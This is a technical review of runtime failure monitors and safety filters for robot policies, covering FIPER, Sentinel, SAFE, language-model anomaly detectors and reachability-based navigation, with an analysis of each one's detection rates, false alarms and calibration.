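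The FIPER monitor measures how scattered the plans are at a single moment. It samples a batch of plans, sorts the planned positions for each future step into bins, and computes the entropy, which is low when a few bins contain all the plans. Suppose five of ten plans pass 9 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and five pass 9 centimetres to the right. With bins 2 centimetres wide, the plans fill two bins and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the ten plans are instead spaced evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, they fill ten bins and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. Variance would be higher in the first case (81 square centimetres, compared with 33 in the second), although the second policy is the one without a clear plan.

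Neither score detects a policy that steadily carries out a wrong plan, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress. The prompt includes the elapsed time and the time limit, which the model needs to distinguish a slow robot from one that has failed. The model also needs the whole video. When Agia gave GPT-4o a single image in a simulated box-closing task, the model classified every successful run as a failure. With video, it recognised 91% of the successes.

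### Unfamiliar observations

The policy's inputs can also provide a score. FIPER uses *random network distillation*, which compares the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary. The second is trained to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. It reproduces them less accurately on unfamiliar observations, so the distance between the two outputs serves as the score. Both networks receive the output of the policy's image encoder instead of the raw image, which focuses the score on differences that can affect the policy's actions.

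Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores within a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their new score, logpZO, comes from a network v that learns to transform observations into random noise. During training, each observation O is paired with a noise vector Z, and the network predicts the difference Z − O at points on the straight line between them. During operation, the monitor takes one full step from the new observation and computes

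Ẑ = O + v(O), score = |Ẑ|².

Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the noise vector, and therefore the observation, is improbable. Another, simpler explanation is that the score measures how badly the network performs its training task on a new input, much as random network distillation does. At the start of the line, the network receives O but no information about Z. If training pairs O and Z at random, Z averages to zero and the best prediction is −O. A well-trained network would then give a Ẑ near zero for familiar observations and fail to cancel O for unfamiliar ones.

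### Internal features of a vision-language-action policy

A policy that can follow many instructions will often face new tasks, and an alarm at everything unfamiliar would make it useless. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains a classifier on both successful and failed runs of several tasks and tests it on others. The classifier reads the vector e that the VLA policy computes in its last layer, just before it produces an action. In the simpler version, a small network g converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total,

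s_t = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(e_t).

Training pushes this total up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. Training needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second version replaces g with an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

Plots of these vectors for one policy, π₀-FAST, on ten simulated tasks motivated the method. The vectors from failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed. But on a real robot, the plots showed no clear separation and the classifier did worse.

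The following table gives the *ROC-AUC*, the percentage of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher score. Random guessing gives 50. The simulation figures are averages over four combinations of policy and benchmark. The real robot performed 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and three randomly chosen tasks were left out of training.

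| | Simulation, training tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, training tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, running total | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Distance to stored vectors | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| logpZO, adapted to these vectors | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |

The learned classifier outperforms comparing distances to stored successes and failures by about 4 points in simulation and by 5 points on the real robot's new tasks. The 5-point gap is about as large as the variation between different choices of the three tasks. A score of 64 means that, when a successful run is paired with a failed one, the successful run looks more dangerous about a third of the time. The results therefore support using the classifier on tasks like those in its training data much more than on new ones.

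### From a score to an alarm

A running total rises with time, which can make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the benchmarks used by *SAFE*, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time is up, so run length alone would separate the two perfectly. The ROC-AUC comparison avoids this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one. Römer and colleagues found that running totals did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, and concluded that the totals distinguished failures largely by run length. Run length can't fully explain Sentinel's performance, because in Agia's data the total also grew faster in failing runs.

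A detector that uses only the latest score can raise a false alarm over one odd image. FIPER instead adds up the scores from a short window of recent decisions. In tests by Römer and colleagues, this produced far fewer false alarms than single scores and earlier alarms than a total over the whole run.

The threshold can also vary with time. Scores tend to be low at the start of a run and higher at difficult moments, so a constant threshold high enough for the difficult moments is too lenient elsewhere. FAIL-Detect calculates the average score at each moment from half of the calibration runs. It then uses the other half to set the threshold far enough above this average that nearly all successful runs stay below it from start to finish.

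Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does, while FIPER requires both of its scores to exceed their thresholds. If each part or score has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on its own, the combined rate is at most 10% under Sentinel's rule and at most 5% under FIPER's. However, FIPER's rule can miss more failures, because it misses every failure that either score misses.

### How many failures the monitors catch

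In the box-closing task with unfamiliar object sizes, Sentinel's consistency score detected 99% of the failures and flagged 7% of the successes. In tests where the policy mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, the score detected only 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. Agia also tested a real mobile robot that had to push a chair to a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

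| | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the planned actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Consistency score | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both parts of Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Detecting ten out of ten failures is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69%, so the test can't show that the combination catches nearly all failures.

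Xu and colleagues tested their scores on four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They also tested them on two real arms that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some runs, they moved the camera, crumpled the towel or used one of a new colour. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy, which weights failures and successes equally, of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. No single score did this well overall, because the best one differed between settings. logpZO was among the best three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. Sentinel's consistency score was the best in four, but it required 256 sampled plans and so took 1.45 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

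Römer and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. They express the time of the alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

| | Balanced accuracy | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency score | 68% | 42% |
| logpZO | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, observations only | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, plans only | 74% | 25% |
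| FIPER, both | 78% | 30% |

For every method, they chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across these same tasks, so the results in all five rows are probably somewhat better than a user could expect on a new task. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, Sentinel reached 71% here but more than 90% in Agia's tests. Different rules for adding up the scores and setting the threshold may explain the gap.

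### Detecting a failure and predicting it

An alarm can prevent a failure only if it comes before the robot enters the unsafe set. The useful measure is therefore the *lead time*, how long before entry the alarm comes. Without a model of the robot's motion, nobody knows when it enters the set, so studies of these monitors report other times.

Xu and colleagues compare the time of the alarm with the average length of a successful run. logpZO usually raised its alarm before that point, whereas Sentinel's score did so later in nearly all simulated settings. But an alarm before the average finishing time can still come after the failure has begun. In their examples, the alarm goes off promptly, but only once the nut slips from the gripper or both arms drop the hammer.

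An early average detection time can also be meaningless. On the chair task, a method that measures the distance between new observations and clusters of familiar ones raised its alarms at the start of the run, but its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Römer and colleagues therefore propose a combined measure in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. A monitor that flags every run immediately scores 0.5, as does one that identifies every failure correctly but only at the last moment. FIPER scored 0.65, a modest improvement over the best earlier method's 0.60.

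*SAFE* comes closest to measuring lead time. People watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over from the robot, and the classifier often raised its alarm earlier. For π₀-FAST in simulation, it flagged about 40% of the failures after just one time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the classifier was probably responding to the scene or the instruction. Such an alarm could be useful for declining a task, but it doesn't identify when the run goes wrong.

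The human marks also tend to be late. If the robot froze or kept missing an object, the annotators waited for a few seconds or several attempts before marking a failure. Some runs looked fine until time ran out, and the annotators marked those at the end. An alarm that precedes such a mark by several seconds may therefore give less warning than it seems to. The annotators also worked from recordings, so the comparison doesn't show whether taking over at the alarm would have prevented the failure.

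### What a calibrated false-alarm rate means in use

All four monitors set their thresholds on successful runs, so the conformal rule can bound their false alarms but not their misses. *SAFE* uses failed runs to improve its score. It could set its threshold on some of them to bound misses instead, but it doesn't, so it has no guarantee of catching a given share of failures.

The practical meaning of a false-alarm rate depends first on whether it applies to each decision or to a whole run. A robot that makes 15 decisions a second makes 900 a minute. If 1% of them cause a false alarm, the operator gets an average of about 9 false alarms a minute, even if the errors are not independent. A limit of 5% per run is far stricter. With 30-second runs, the robot completes 120 runs and causes at most about 6 false alarms an hour. If errors are independent, meeting this limit would require a false-alarm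 rate of about 1 in 8,800 per decision.

The most accurate version of FIPER sets a separate threshold for each moment in a run, so that a fixed share of successful runs exceeds it at that moment. The bound on false alarms per run doesn't apply to this version, because a run has many chances to exceed a threshold. Römer and colleagues also report two versions designed to satisfy the bound.

| Threshold when both scores must exceed it | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Mean time of alarm |
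|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment, no bound per run | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum length |
| Time-varying band with a bound per run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, with a bound per run | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The permitted false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%, but even the two bounded versions exceeded them. One reason is that the test runs included changed conditions, such as new block sizes, to which the bound doesn't apply. Another is that the observation score was fitted to the same runs that were used to set its threshold. Familiar runs get lower scores than new ones, so the threshold was probably too low.

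A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, that share would be higher for a policy that failed more often.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
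|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Tests often use about as many failed runs as successful ones, as in the last row. Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many alarms would be false when failures are rare either, because it gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. With FIPER's most accurate threshold and 20 failures in 1,000 runs, about 18 of 361 alarms would be real. The actual share might be higher, since a policy that rarely fails usually operates in familiar conditions, where the monitor would flag fewer successful runs.

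A monitor can be acceptable even if most of its alarms are false. In the first row, the operator makes about 2.7 unnecessary checks for each failure caught. These checks are worthwhile if each takes ten seconds and the alarm comes in time to stop the robot from breaking an expensive object, but not if a failure only means that the robot has to pick up a block again.

Both kinds of calibration weaken when conditions change. Xu and colleagues set thresholds for the real arms in normal conditions, then tested them with the crumpled towel or the new colour. Most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Collecting new calibration runs in each setting helped, but the policy must succeed there several times before the monitor is ready. When *SAFE*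 moved from training tasks to new ones, its false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. A threshold set on dangerous cases would have a similar weakness, because a new kind of failure could score lower than the old ones and go unnoticed.

### Compared with reachability analysis

These monitors are easier to attach to an existing policy than a safety filter is. FAIL-Detect and FIPER need at most a few dozen successful runs for calibration, and the classifier in *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond to each decision. But each method requires something of the policy. Sentinel's consistency score needs overlapping plans, so it can't monitor OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time. Sampling ten plans instead of one makes π₀ about 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower. *SAFE* requires access to the policy's internal features, which a supplier may not provide.

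These monitors do not indicate whether a failure is still avoidable. For the car whose policy brakes too gently, a monitor trained on the outcomes of its runs will probably raise the same alarm at 15 metres from the wall, where full braking would still prevent a crash, as at 8 metres, where the crash is unavoidable. The label "this run failed" describes at best the policy's closed-loop unsafe set, and it also covers runs that failed only because they were too slow.

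A safety value function provides both this distinction and a fallback action. When one of these monitors raises an alarm, the robot needs a response that someone has prepared in advance, such as stopping, moving back or calling an operator. Stopping is sensible for an arm that keeps missing a block, but it doesn't help an arm holding an open bag whose contents are already sliding out.

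## Flagging misleading scenes with a language model

A robot can misread a scene even when every object in it is familiar and the robot's object detector works correctly. Tesla cars have disengaged their Autopilot because of switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck, and have braked suddenly for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The traffic lights and stop signs were in the image, but they did not apply to the driver because of where they appeared. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole.

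The monitor uses a language model to recognise misleading scenes. Like the monitors based on the policy's own outputs, it does not compute a reachable set or take any action.

### From an image to a verdict

The monitor takes an image from the vehicle's front camera twice a second. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts text queries, searches each image for a long list of phrases. Elhafsi and colleagues made this list by pairing objects with descriptions of their surroundings, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". A program then inserts the detected phrases into a fixed prompt and sends it to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI language model.

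The prompt makes the model answer four questions about each object:

1. Is it common to see this while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. The prompt also contains a worked example with a cyclist, a car and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. The example classifies the balloon as an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green light.

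The language model receives only text, so the verdict depends heavily on the wording. For example, a "truck carrying a traffic light" is abnormal, unlike a "traffic light" alone. The model flagged a "house on the sidewalk" because it interpreted the phrase as a house blocking the way. It also failed to flag one stop sign on a billboard because the vehicle should be able to obey stop signs. In that case and in one false alarm, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict.

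### The driving test

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in the driving simulator CARLA, on 20 ordinary drives and 49 with an anomaly. The anomalies were stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and unexpected objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. A simple rule-based planner drove the car, and the misleading signs and lights made it stop in the middle of intersections or on the motorway. The last two columns of the table show the results when perfect scene descriptions from the simulator replaced those from the object detector.

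| | Anomalies found | Normal images flagged | Anomalies found, perfect descriptions | Normal images flagged, perfect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | – | 9% | – | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | – | 46% | – | 15% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 15 of 16 | 14% | 16 of 16 | 4% |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 16 of 19 | 20% | 19 of 19 | 6% |
| Unexpected objects | 15 of 15 | 7% | 15 of 15 | 0% |

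The monitor found 46 of the 50 anomalies. But it also flagged 46% of the images from the ordinary traffic-light drives, which at two images a second is almost one false alarm per second. With perfect descriptions, it found every anomaly and flagged only 15% of the ordinary images, or about 18 false alarms a minute. Most of the errors therefore came from the object detector. The detector often reported billboards where there were none, and it described one real stop sign as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

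The scoring rule favoured the monitor because an anomaly counted as found if the monitor flagged at least one image while the anomaly was in view, whereas false alarms were counted image by image. A monitor that flagged 20% of all images at random, matching the false-alarm rate in the drives with trucks, would find 67% of anomalies in view for five images and 89% of those in view for ten. The real monitor found 84% of the traffic lights on trucks, so this figure alone is weak evidence that it recognised them. The result with perfect descriptions is more convincing because the monitor found every anomaly, whereas random flagging at 6% would find only 27% of those in view for five images and 46% of those in view for ten.

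### Comparison with detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Elhafsi and colleagues ran two OOD detectors on the same drives. One was SCOD, the uncertainty measure that Chakraborty and colleagues later tried on TaxiNet. The other used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the ordinary drives, relative to how much those features usually vary. For a second test, which was to detect mistakes by the car's own object detector in the ordinary drives, they lowered both OOD detectors' thresholds so that they raised many more alarms.

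| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic anomalies found | 92% | 30% | 48% |
| Normal images flagged | 22% | 7% | 21% |
| Perception errors found | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| Error-free images flagged | 42% | 46% | 55% |

In the first test, the language model found about twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis detector, though both flagged almost the same share of normal images and benefited from the same scoring rule. Frequent alarms alone therefore don't explain the language model's result. The comparison with SCOD is less clear, because SCOD raised far fewer false alarms.

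The ranking was reversed in the second test. The language model flagged images with perception errors less often than images without them, so its alarms were useless for detecting these errors. Elhafsi and colleagues credit the Mahalanobis distance with some ability to detect them, but it too flagged error-free images more often. Only SCOD was useful in this test. A robot that needs both kinds of warning would have to run both types of monitor.

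### Look-alike objects on a table

The second experiment used CLIPort, a learned policy that moves objects according to written instructions. A simulated arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. In 250 runs, the scene included an extra object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. In another 250, the extra object resembled neither. The language model again received perfect descriptions from the simulator and was prompted to flag any resemblance "just in case".

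The language model flagged 86% of the look-alikes and 16% of the neutral objects, so its output largely matched the researchers' own classification. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and reconstructs images but does so poorly for unfamiliar ones, flagged 51% of the look-alikes and 24% of the neutral objects.

They were of little use for predicting whether the policy would fail.

| | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
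|---|---|---|
| Look-alike object | 103 of 114 (90%) | 113 of 136 (83%) |
| Neutral object | 22 of 136 (16%) | 17 of 114 (15%) |

In both rows, the model flagged a slightly larger share of the successes than of the failures. Across all 500 runs, the policy failed in 51% of the flagged runs and 49% of the others. One reason for this small difference is that the policy also failed in about 30% of runs without any additional object, for example by repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table. A description of the scene contains no clue to such failures. The prompt also doesn't specify which look-alikes this policy can handle, and Elhafsi and colleagues name this lack of information about the robot's abilities as a main limitation.

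### Keeping recovery plans open while the model reasons

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) measured how long a drone waits for a chain-of-thought answer over the network. GPT-3.5 took 3 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 19. The paper's system, AESOP, therefore combines a fast check, a slow language model and a planner that allows for the delay.

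The fast check turns the description of each scene into an *embedding*, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this vector with stored embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation and raises an alarm if even the most similar ones are too different. The threshold is set so that 95% of the stored scenes would pass. Object detection and embedding together took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer. Sinha and colleagues note on their project page that this check detects only a difference from earlier experience and does not predict failure. After an alarm, the slow model determines whether the robot can carry on or should go to one of several *recovery regions*, where it can stay safely, such as an alternative landing site.

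The planner must keep these regions reachable until the slow model returns its decision. In each control cycle, it computes one plan for the task and one recovery plan for each region, which must reach that region within T steps. If the slow model needs at most K steps to respond, all the recovery plans must share their first K actions, and the task plan must share its first action with them.

Suppose a drone can fly 1 unit per step, has landing sites 6 units to its left and 6 units to its right, and must land within 8 steps of an alarm. The slow model takes 2 steps to choose a site. If the drone flies 2 units to the right in the meantime, the left site is 8 units away and only 6 steps remain. The shared actions exclude that move, so the drone hovers and can still reach either site once the model has chosen.

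Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then respects its motion constraints at all times and reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the motion model is exact, the planner has a solution at the start, and the answer arrives within K steps. The robot's safety also depends on the fast check and the slow model being right, which the proof doesn't guarantee. The fast check may miss the anomaly, and the slow model may choose the wrong region or wrongly decide to carry on.

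In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the region that the language model had chosen. The success rate was 15% for a planner that looked for a recovery plan only after the model's verdict, and 23% for the earlier fallback-safe MPC, which keeps a recovery plan but ignores the model's delay. Planning for the delay therefore helped, but the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, half the average time GPT-3.5 later needed. Allowing more time forces the drone to fly more cautiously or leaves it with fewer regions to choose from.

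In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for an intervention in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The complete system was also demonstrated on a real drone, which landed elsewhere when another drone occupied its landing spot. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, the language model correctly let the drone continue.

Storing embeddings of images instead of descriptions would make the object detector unnecessary, but it brings back the problem of false alarms on unfamiliar streets. On the driving scenes from 2023, a fast check using CLIP, a network that embeds images and text, flagged 5% of the normal images. When the stored images came only from other routes, it flagged 57%. The embeddings evidently reflected the look of a street as well as its meaning.

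### Reasoning before the alarm

The robot doesn't have to wait if the slow reasoning is already done. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further with FORTRESS, a system that does this reasoning during normal operation. A vision-language model marks possible refuges in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and the robot stores their positions. Another model lists general types of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

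When a monitor raises an alarm, an object detector describes what is near each position x that the planner considers. The planner treats x as forbidden if

distance(description at x, type of danger) < Δ

for any type on the list. The distance is measured between embeddings, and Δ is calibrated so that only a small, chosen share of known safe descriptions falls below it. The planner then searches for a path to a refuge that avoids both obstacles and forbidden positions. In this way, judgements about meaning become a failure set that an ordinary planner can use. For a four-legged ANYmal robot, for example, a person and a ladder were each acceptable, but a person on a ladder was not.

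The following results are for descriptions that the ANYmal collected in a room under construction. The FORTRESS row uses the best of three embedding models.

| | Dangerous descriptions recognised | Safe descriptions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 89% | 40% | 64% |

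With the other two embedding models, FORTRESS reached only 73% and 66% accuracy, and a different embedding model was best on each of the three datasets in the study. Users therefore cannot count on its small lead in accuracy. It also missed 18% of the dangerous descriptions, while o4-mini missed none. The stronger argument for FORTRESS is that it does not need an answer from a reasoning model in an emergency.

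### Faster models and their accuracy

Vision-language models have also become fast enough to monitor a road directly. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running one alongside a car's normal software, once or twice a second, and handing control to a fail-safe system when the model detects an anomaly. They use Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model trained for robotics, and limit its answers to a few words. A more efficient method of computing attention and a compressed 4-bit format reduced the time per answer from about 25 seconds to 0.5. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 350 metres in 25 seconds and 7 metres in half a second. The uncompressed 16-bit version took 0.49 seconds with the same attention method, so the compression probably saved memory more than time.

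Accuracy remains the larger problem. On still images of roads, a version compressed with NF4, another 4-bit format, recognised 47% of the damaged ones (its recall), and 83% of its alarms were correct. On video, recall with NF4 fell to 10.6%, so a compressed model needs testing on the kind of input it will receive in the car.

Newer general-purpose models also miss many failures in manipulation. When Tabbara and colleagues tested whether models could detect disturbed objects, GPT-5.5 detected 52.8% of the failures and accepted 91.2% of the safe cases. RoboBrain2.0-32B, an open robotics model, detected 85.6% of the failures but accepted only 35.6% of the safe cases.

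These figures are not directly comparable with the 92% from 2023, because the tasks differ and the newer tests score each case separately. If errors were independent, a monitor that recognised an anomaly in 47% of images would have a 96% chance of flagging it at least once in five images. But successive images are similar and a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Some researchers avoid the delay by leaving out the language model. *RC-NF* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the objects normally move together, and raises an alarm when their motion becomes improbable.

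### Forbidden areas from spoken instructions

A person can also judge what is unsafe and leave the robot to locate it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for wheeled robots that accepts instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 draws a box around the area in the camera image, and a depth camera provides the distances needed to project the box onto the floor. The robot adds this patch of floor to its failure set, recomputes its safety value function over position and heading, and uses the updated function in a switching filter.

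The calculation starts from the old value function instead of the margin, which saves time because most values far from the new area don't change. This is valid because a larger failure set can only lower the values, so the calculation approaches the new solution from above. In one simulated room, the update still took 3 seconds, long enough for a robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second to travel 3 metres. An instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, so the filter could only choose the actions that would get the robot out as fast as possible.

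When the instruction came at the start, the robot avoided the forbidden area in both simulated rooms and in a real test with caution tape. On the real robot, the detour lengthened the trip from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds. A planner given the same forbidden area but no safety filter either collided or drove through the area in all three settings.

The filter can protect only the area that the detector marks, and that area depends on how the hazard is worded. For an exercise corner in one of the simulated rooms, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one four times too large. An oversized area gets in the robot's way, but an undersized one is more dangerous because the filter treats the rest of the corner as free floor. The system never removes anything from the failure set, so an area marked by mistake stays forbidden. *From Words to Safety*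 (2025) describes a related system in which a language model translates the instruction into a structured specification, which a predictive filter then enforces using a three-dimensional map of objects.

The language-conditioned filter by Tabbara and colleagues takes the text as an input to its learned value function, so it needs no new calculation. They tested instructions to avoid objects and instructions about order, such as "grasp the red cube" followed by "grasp the blue cube". The task controller always reached for the nearest block, which was never the right one at the start. With the filter using camera images, the arm grasped the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four. It completed the stack in 52% of runs with three blocks and in none with four, partly because the arm knocked into blocks it had already stacked or moved out of the camera's view.

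In another test, the instruction named a cube of a certain colour, but the block of that colour was a cylinder. The arm still followed the intended order in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues leave open whether a filter should act on the closest match or refuse, because the answer depends on what the user meant.

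## Applications to navigation and locomotion

Wheeled robots suit reachability analysis well because three to five state variables describe their motion, a laser scanner or depth camera measures the distance to obstacles, and stopping is usually a safe fallback. The main difficulty is that a robot discovers its surroundings only as it drives, and people may be moving through them. Legged robots are harder still, because their state has dozens of variables and stopping in mid-stride can make them fall.

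### Treating unseen space as an obstacle

A robot entering an unknown building has no map from which to compute its unsafe set. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) solves this by treating all unseen space as an obstacle. The robot starts in a small area known to be free, computes its safety value function for that area, and drives with a switching filter. As the sensor reveals more free space, the robot removes that space from the failure set and updates the value function.

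With this rule, the sensing range limits the speed. If the braking car's sensors detect 10 metres of free road, it can drive at 10 metres per second, but 20 metres per second would require 40 metres. A narrow field of view has a similar effect. In simulation, the filter intervened more often with a camera than with a laser scanner that covered all directions.

If nothing in the building moves, the known free space can only grow as the robot explores. A safe set computed from an older map may therefore leave out some safe states, but it won't include unsafe ones, so the robot can rely on it until the next update is ready. Slow updates still cause unnecessary interventions, and recomputing all the values took an average of 21 to 52 seconds for a car with three state variables.

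Bajcsy and colleagues therefore start from the old values and reset only the newly seen states to their margins. These starting values never exceed the new margins, so the computed values may be too low but not too high. The calculation begins with the newly seen states and their neighbours and spreads further only while values keep changing. An update took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on average and was too cautious in about 0.2% to 0.5% of the state space.

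They also combined the filter with a learned planner that chooses the next waypoint from a camera image. In a simulated office, the planner alone drove the robot into a door that blocked most of its view. With the filter, the robot first turned in place to see more of the room and then went through the doorway. A real TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, reached its goal with the filter but hit a chair without it.

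The comparison on the TurtleBot covered only one route, so it provides little evidence of how often the filter prevents collisions. The researchers had also mapped the room in advance, because live mapping was slow and inaccurate, and gave the filter only the part of the map within the camera's view. The guarantee assumes that the sensor detects every obstacle within its range, but this experiment did not test that assumption. A glass door that looks like free space would violate it, as would a person who walks into an area that the map shows as free.

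### Safe and unsafe waypoints in a camera image

*Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation* (Toufighi, 2024) trains a network to judge the safety of waypoints without a map, using a colour camera image and the robot's current speed. The network outputs the coefficients of a polynomial whose sign separates safe waypoints from unsafe ones. Each waypoint consists of a position, heading and speed that the robot could reach within six seconds.

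The labels come from reachability analysis in three-dimensional scans of real buildings. A program places the robot at a random state, renders the camera image and samples reachable waypoints. It computes a smooth path to each waypoint and looks up the lowest safety value along that path. A waypoint counts as safe if this value is above a small threshold. The values account for the robot's motion, so the same image can have a larger unsafe area at a higher speed, which a network that only recognises obstacles in the image could not detect.

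Toufighi trained the network on 175,000 examples from two areas of the scans and tested it on a third. It flagged 91.2% of the unsafe waypoints, and 86.7% of its flags were correct. Together with the overall accuracy of 85.7%, these figures imply that it also flagged roughly a quarter of the safe waypoints. A simpler network that judges one waypoint at a time flagged slightly more of the unsafe ones, 93.8%. But with the polynomial, the network processes each image only once, in about 0.1 seconds, and checking any number of waypoints afterwards takes very little computation.

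The network missed about one unsafe waypoint in eleven, a high rate for a system that would have to prevent collisions on its own. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. The labels reflect the complete map, including obstacles the camera cannot see, so for a waypoint behind a corner the network can rely only on similar places in its training data. Its accuracy therefore depends on new buildings resembling those in the training data, whereas the method of Bajcsy and colleagues would keep the robot out of the hidden area.

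In the hardware test, a person steered a TurtleBot 2 by remote control while the network drew its boundary on the camera images. The boundaries looked plausible, although the network had no additional training for the new building. The network did not control the robot, and Toufighi reports no error or collision rate.

### Learned safety values for new maps and pedestrians

Derajić keeps the distance measurements but uses networks to avoid solving the reachability problem again for each new map. In his methods for static surroundings, one network takes a local map of distances to the nearest obstacles and produces the weights of a second, smaller network, which computes the safety value of any nearby state. A grid solver provides the training labels. The controller can query the small network many times before the next map arrives. The filters ran at several hundred hertz in his tests.

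Safety values can also improve a planner that looks only a short time ahead. Suppose the braking robot plans a single step that ends 5 units from the wall at speed 3. The plan contains no collision, but no later plan can prevent one. Derajić requires every plan to end in a state with a nonnegative safety value, which rules this plan out. In his simulations, planners with this requirement succeeded considerably more often than planners that only checked distances, and the difference was clearest for the shortest plans.

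Safety filters for navigation around moving people depend on assumptions about what those people will do next. Derajić trains a network on one robot and one pedestrian, described by their relative position and motion. The filter evaluates the network for each nearby person and combines the results with a smooth minimum. For m people, the smooth minimum lies below the true minimum by at most ln(m)/β, where the constant β sets how closely the two match. With two people and β = 10, the difference is at most 0.07.

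Combining pairs can make an unsafe state look safe, as in the pursuit with two evaders. Here, this happens when the robot can avoid one person only by hitting another. Derajić did not measure how often such conflicts occurred in his simulated crowds. At every crowd density he tested, the filter still did better than his planner, which predicts the movement of all obstacles together.

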